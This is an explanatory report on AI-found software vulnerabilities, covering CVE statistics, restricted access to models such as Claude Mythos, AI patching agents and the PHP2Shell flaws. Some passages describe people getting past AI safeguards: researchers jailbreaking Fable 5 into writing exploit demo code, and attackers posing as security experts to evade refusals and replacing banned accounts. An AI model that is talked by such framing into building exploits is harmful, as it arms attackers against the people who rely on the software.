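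A CVE number means that an organisation authorised to issue one has accepted a report as a distinct vulnerability. It doesn't mean that the flaw is severe or easy for an attacker to use. Some open-source projects assign the numbers automatically, which inflates the totals. *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the example of about 5,000 CVE records that mentioned the Linux kernel between January and August 2026. Google had not seen attackers use any of these flaws as a zero-day.

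A vendor's credit shows who reported a flaw, but not how much of the work AI did. Apple's credit to Big Sleep would look the same however much of the work Google's engineers had done. CVE records have no standard field for AI's part in a discovery either, so anyone counting AI-found flaws has to rely on what the finders choose to make public.

CVE counts are also far lower than the companies' totals. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, in July Garrity could match only 126 published CVE records to the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic had announced. Most of those findings were unchecked or undisclosed at the time, so the gap is weak evidence that they were false.

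### How AI-found flaws differ from the rest

In *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, published on 30 September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group tried to compare flaws that AI had probably discovered with other flaws. It used data on disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026. Half of the probable AI discoveries allow remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run their own code on someone else's machine from a distance. The figure for other flaws is 26%.

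Markovic (2026) reports this under the headline *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, which goes further than the data support. Google also rated each flaw's risk on its own scale, which differs from CVSS. It rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium-risk, compared with 28% of the others, and 39% as low-risk, compared with 69%. But Antipov includes the high-risk figures, which are 4% and 3%, so almost the whole difference is between low and medium. High-risk flaws matter most to attackers because they can be exploited reliably and usually on a wide scale, as a Google analyst explains in Greig (2026), *Google*, an article for the news site The Record.

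*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google thinks the difference largely reflects where researchers point their agents. Google doesn't conclude that AI is naturally better at finding serious flaws. A team that searches critical infrastructure will find more dangerous flaws than one that scans everything, whether people or AI systems do the searching. A fair test would give both the same code.

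The way Google sorted the flaws could also distort the result. Because AI-found flaws have no standard label, some must have ended up in the other group. Cloud companies also often fix flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE number. Companies may be more eager to mention AI when the flaw is impressive, which would make AI's finds look more serious than they are. Neither Mascellino nor Greig gives the number of AI-found flaws in Google's sample, so their readers can't judge how reliable the 50% figure is.

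Garrity counted 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities in his report on the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. This is compatible with Google's result, since a flaw can allow remote code execution even if no attacker ever uses it.

Attackers did exploit CVE-2026-1731, a flaw that an AI agent called Hacktron found in BeyondTrust's software for giving staff remote access to company systems. BeyondTrust released a patch in early February. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its publication and five more groups within a week, although it would already have counted as patched in a table like Anthropic's.

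## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

An attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender has to deal with nearly all of them. In *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence work, compares attackers to players shooting at a massive goal and argues that AI is now reducing their advantage.

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI argue that AI helps defenders more than attackers. Their argument assumes that defenders can find flaws before attackers use them, that defenders can have the strongest models first, and that maintainers will fix the flaws in time. Google argues mainly for the first assumption, and Anthropic and OpenAI for the second. All three companies have built tools meant to help maintainers fix flaws in time.

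In no known article does Lakshmanan endorse any of these premises in his own words. The Hacker News attributes them to the companies. It comes closest to giving an opinion in its April 2026 report on GPT-5.4-Cyber, where it calls AI systems "inherently dual-use" without attributing the phrase to anyone. The phrase favours neither attackers nor defenders, and it isn't clear who wrote the report.

### Finding flaws before attackers use them

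In July 2025 Google announced that it had stopped an attack on SQLite before it started. Its analysts had found signs that hackers were preparing to use a zero-day, but they couldn't tell which flaw it was. They passed their few clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. The flaw, CVE-2025-6965, affects every version of SQLite before 3.50.2.

That account of who did what comes from a statement Google gave to The Hacker News, and it is the most useful part of the article. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, had credited only "the combination of threat intelligence and Big Sleep". According to the statement, the analysts knew an attack was coming, and the agent's job was to find the flaw behind it. Joyce adds that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand, knowing the attackers might strike soon.

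Anyone can check that the flaw existed and which versions contain it. But Google didn't name the attackers or publish the traces, so readers have to trust its claims that the hackers had this particular flaw and hadn't already used it. Walker believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability, but that depends on the same unpublished evidence.

Google called the SQLite flaw "critical," which was too strong a word for a severity score of 7.2. SQLite's maintainers also say that attackers can exploit it only if they can already run their own database commands inside an application.

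Even if Google's account is entirely accurate, the attackers found this flaw first. The case shows that a defender with good intelligence can catch up in time, which is valuable but falls short of the premise. Few defenders have a threat intelligence department to supply the clues, and the volunteers who maintain most open-source projects don't.

Claude Mythos has produced better evidence for the premise. Anthropic reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. The FFmpeg flaw was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Both flaws were unknown to the developers, though an attacker could have found one and kept quiet.

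Attackers can run the same kind of search. Joyce wrote in July 2025 that Google had not yet seen "an agentic attacker or an agentic attack", but that she expected both. That November, The Hacker News reported Anthropic's finding that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding agent in mid-September to attack about 30 organisations, with some success. A year later, attackers' agents found the MONAI Label zero-day before any defender did.

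Defenders have a lasting advantage with new code because they can inspect it before anyone depends on it. That is why the SQLite flaw Big Sleep found in 2024 never reached an official release. Defenders don't get this head start with old code. Once both sides have a capable model, they can start searching the same decades-old program on the same day, and defenders have to find every serious flaw in it.

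### Giving defenders the strongest models first

Restricting access to a model is one way to give defenders the head start they otherwise lack. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it did not release the model to the public. It gave access to its Project Glasswing partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, so the partners were to find and fix what vulnerabilities they could in the meantime.

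The difference between models can be large enough to justify this. Bruce Schneier and David Lie write in an essay on Schneier on Security that Mythos turned a set of Firefox vulnerabilities into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship produced two.

OpenAI adopted a broader version of the same policy a week later. According to The Hacker News, it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant of its main model adapted for defensive work, through a vetting programme that it was expanding to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

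The head start was short. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It had the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, but used classifiers to detect risky requests and sent those requests to a weaker model. In late June, less than twelve weeks after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to a small number of companies and reported that it was competitive with Mythos Preview at building exploits.

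Amazon researchers also got past Fable 5's filters with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to bypass its safety rules. According to Anthropic, the model flagged a few software flaws and wrote demonstration code for one of them. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. The order was meant to keep a strong model away from attackers, but vetted defenders also lost access for two and a half weeks.

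Access has widened since then. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-tier programme. Security professionals apply for the level of access that suits their work, and the filters block fewer of their requests. The Glasswing partners moved into the "Specialized Access" tier. Lakshmanan reported the change the next day.

#### The criminals' AI-built zero-day

Restrictions work only if attackers can't do much with the models they already have. In May 2026 Google gave the first strong reason to doubt that condition. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who together planned a mass attack on a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. They had a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, though an attacker still needed a valid username and password.

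Google had "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to find the flaw and write the exploit, although it didn't think the model was its own Gemini. The script was full of textbook-style explanations, with detailed help menus and tidy formatting. It also included a CVSS score that the model had made up, which a criminal would be unlikely to add by hand.

This is good evidence that an LLM wrote the script, but weaker evidence that an LLM found the flaw. A person could have found it by reading the code and then asked a model to write the script. Google's argument for AI discovery rests partly on the type of flaw. The developer had written a mistaken exception into the login rules. Fuzzers tend to miss such mistakes because they don't make the program crash, but LLMs can detect that the exception contradicts what the developer was trying to do. That makes AI discovery plausible, but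 Google named neither the model nor the tool, so outsiders can't test the claim.

Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker fixed it. Google thinks its discovery "may have prevented" the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the campaign probably also faltered because the criminals made mistakes in implementing it. The Hacker News (2026) reports the fix but omits the "may have" and the criminals' mistakes, and its opening describes the hackers as already "using" the exploit. A reader could easily conclude that the attack was further along, and Google's part in stopping it more certain, than Google claimed.

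The same Google report describes how attackers get more out of publicly available models. Some pose as security experts in their prompts to get past a model's refusals. Others register premium accounts automatically so they can replace any that a company bans. Google also saw hackers experimenting with a free add-on for Claude's coding agent. The add-on contains more than 85,000 past vulnerability cases, which help the model recognise similar mistakes. The Hacker News gives that number as 5,000.

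#### A reporter with two free models

*I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, November 2026) shows how little skill some searches for vulnerabilities now need. Greg Otto, who reports on security for the news site CyberScoop and has no coding experience, asked a free version of Google's Gemini what sort of program a beginner should examine. It suggested add-ons for the website software WordPress, particularly ones that manage files. He chose WPIDE, which more than 40,000 sites use.

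Six hours later, with help from a second free model, he had found, tested and reported a flaw that could let an attacker trick a signed-in administrator's browser into changing the site. An outside security company validated the report within a day, and the flaw received a CVE number.

Otto doubts that the flaw he found will matter much, and he didn't build an attack with it. He also picked an easy kind of target, since add-ons account for over 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities. But his conclusion that "the barrier for discovery has disappeared" for many classes of bugs seems right, and withholding Mythos from the public doesn't prevent people from finding such flaws. The developers of a small add-on are unlikely to get early access to a restricted model.

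#### Who should decide who gets access

Schneier and Lie make a related objection to Project Glasswing. LLMs do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and Anthropic gave early access mainly to the makers of that software. The software in medical devices, industrial controls and regional banks resembles that data less. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could supply the missing expertise, while the specialists who might defend it had no access. Schneier and Lie want researchers and specialists in such fields to have funded access too.

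They also object to a private company deciding which infrastructure gets defended first. If Anthropic overlooks something that a hospital or power grid depends on, the people harmed will have had no say in that decision. They want independent audits, and they want companies to publish overall performance figures, including false alarms. They don't accuse Anthropic of bad faith. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run such projects.

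The objection is good, but the June export order is a reason to be cautious about the remedy. A government issued that order, and it restricted defenders' access more than anything Anthropic had chosen to do. Audits and published figures would avoid that problem because they let outsiders judge a company's choices without giving anyone the power to turn the model off.

Schneier and Lie also report that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. That weakens the case for restricting Mythos, but less than it seems to, because Aisle knew those flaws existed, and finding an unknown flaw in a large program is harder.

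### Fixing flaws in time

A week after the Mythos announcement, *Anthropic's Mythos reveals a growing security gap* (Goldman, 2026) collected the arguments against the third premise. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told Goldman that discovery was outpacing patching, especially in factories and power grids. Tal Kollender, who founded the security company Remedio, called a tool like Mythos an "incredibly expensive alarm". Security teams still have to file tickets, patch systems one at a time and make sure the fixes don't disrupt the business.

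Both work for companies that sell security products, and Goldman's most alarming figure, that over 99% of Mythos's finds were still unpatched, is weak evidence because the project was only a week old. But the problem remained in November, when Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12% of the flaws it had disclosed. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), which announced a project to help open-source maintainers, also accepts that "discovery alone does not protect users".

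The companies reply that AI can write the patches too. Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that does this, in October 2025. Popa and Flynn (2025) explain that humans alone will struggle to keep up as AI finds more flaws. The Hacker News' *Google's New AI Doesn't Just Find Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. CodeMender can also rewrite working code to remove a whole class of flaw, which could help more in the long run than fixing flaws one at a time.

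OpenAI's Aardvark followed later that month. It identifies what a project needs to protect, scans the existing code and then checks each new change. When it finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex writes a patch. The Hacker News (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that Aardvark had helped identify at least ten flaws with CVE numbers. The site writes that Aardvark, CodeMender and a similar product "are being positioned as" tools for finding and fixing flaws continuously, without endorsing that description.

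OpenAI and Google both kept a human reviewer. OpenAI attaches Aardvark's patch to its report so that a person can check it and apply it with one click. In July 2026 Google began attaching CodeMender's patches to OSS-Fuzz reports for projects written in C and C++. CodeMender tests whether each patch compiles, stops the crash and leaves the program's other functions working. Google's engineers then review the patch before the maintainer sees it. Kilian and Ingram's *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) describes this review as temporary.

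Many open-source developers have reportedly received large numbers of AI-written patches that weren't worth the time it took to review them. Some projects now ban AI-written code, and Google doesn't send patches to those projects. So AI shortens the job of writing a fix, but not the maintainer's review or the wait for users to install it, which can last months at a hospital that updates its servers twice a year.

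### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Researchers working partly with an OpenAI model found two flaws that had existed for decades in PHP, a programming language that runs nearly 70% of websites. Either flaw could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives their CVSS severity score as 9.2 and reports that the PHP team scheduled emergency fixes after someone leaked the details.

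The first two premises held up fairly well. Defenders using a strong model had found very serious flaws that people had missed for decades, and had reported them privately. Then the leak ended the period of secrecy that coordinated disclosure depends on. The PHP team released its fixes on 21 October, but Amazon later found that someone had tried to use the flaws four days earlier, on 17 October (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). It isn't known whether that person found the flaws independently or got the idea from the leaked details, and so from the defenders' own discovery.

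Sabin (2026) reports in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that officials from the United States to Japan told companies to install the fix or consider taking their sites down, and that some Wikipedia services went offline until staff had patched them. Researchers at the security company Wiz wrote that exploiting the flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". In the past, such difficulty would have given defenders more time. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Sabin that the time between a flaw existing and an attacker being able to use it was shrinking fast.

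*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale exploitation attempts began soon after the fixes came out. Still, the disaster many people feared had not happened by 27 October. *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had confirmed real attacks, but researchers had not seen mass exploitation. The emergency response may have prevented it, or the attacks may have been too difficult for most criminals. It was also early, and attackers who quietly take over a server have no reason to announce it.

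The fixes covered only PHP versions 8.2 to 8.5, and many servers run outdated versions. On 23 November, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported another flaw that reopened the same attack route, so even administrators who had installed the October fixes at once had to respond again.
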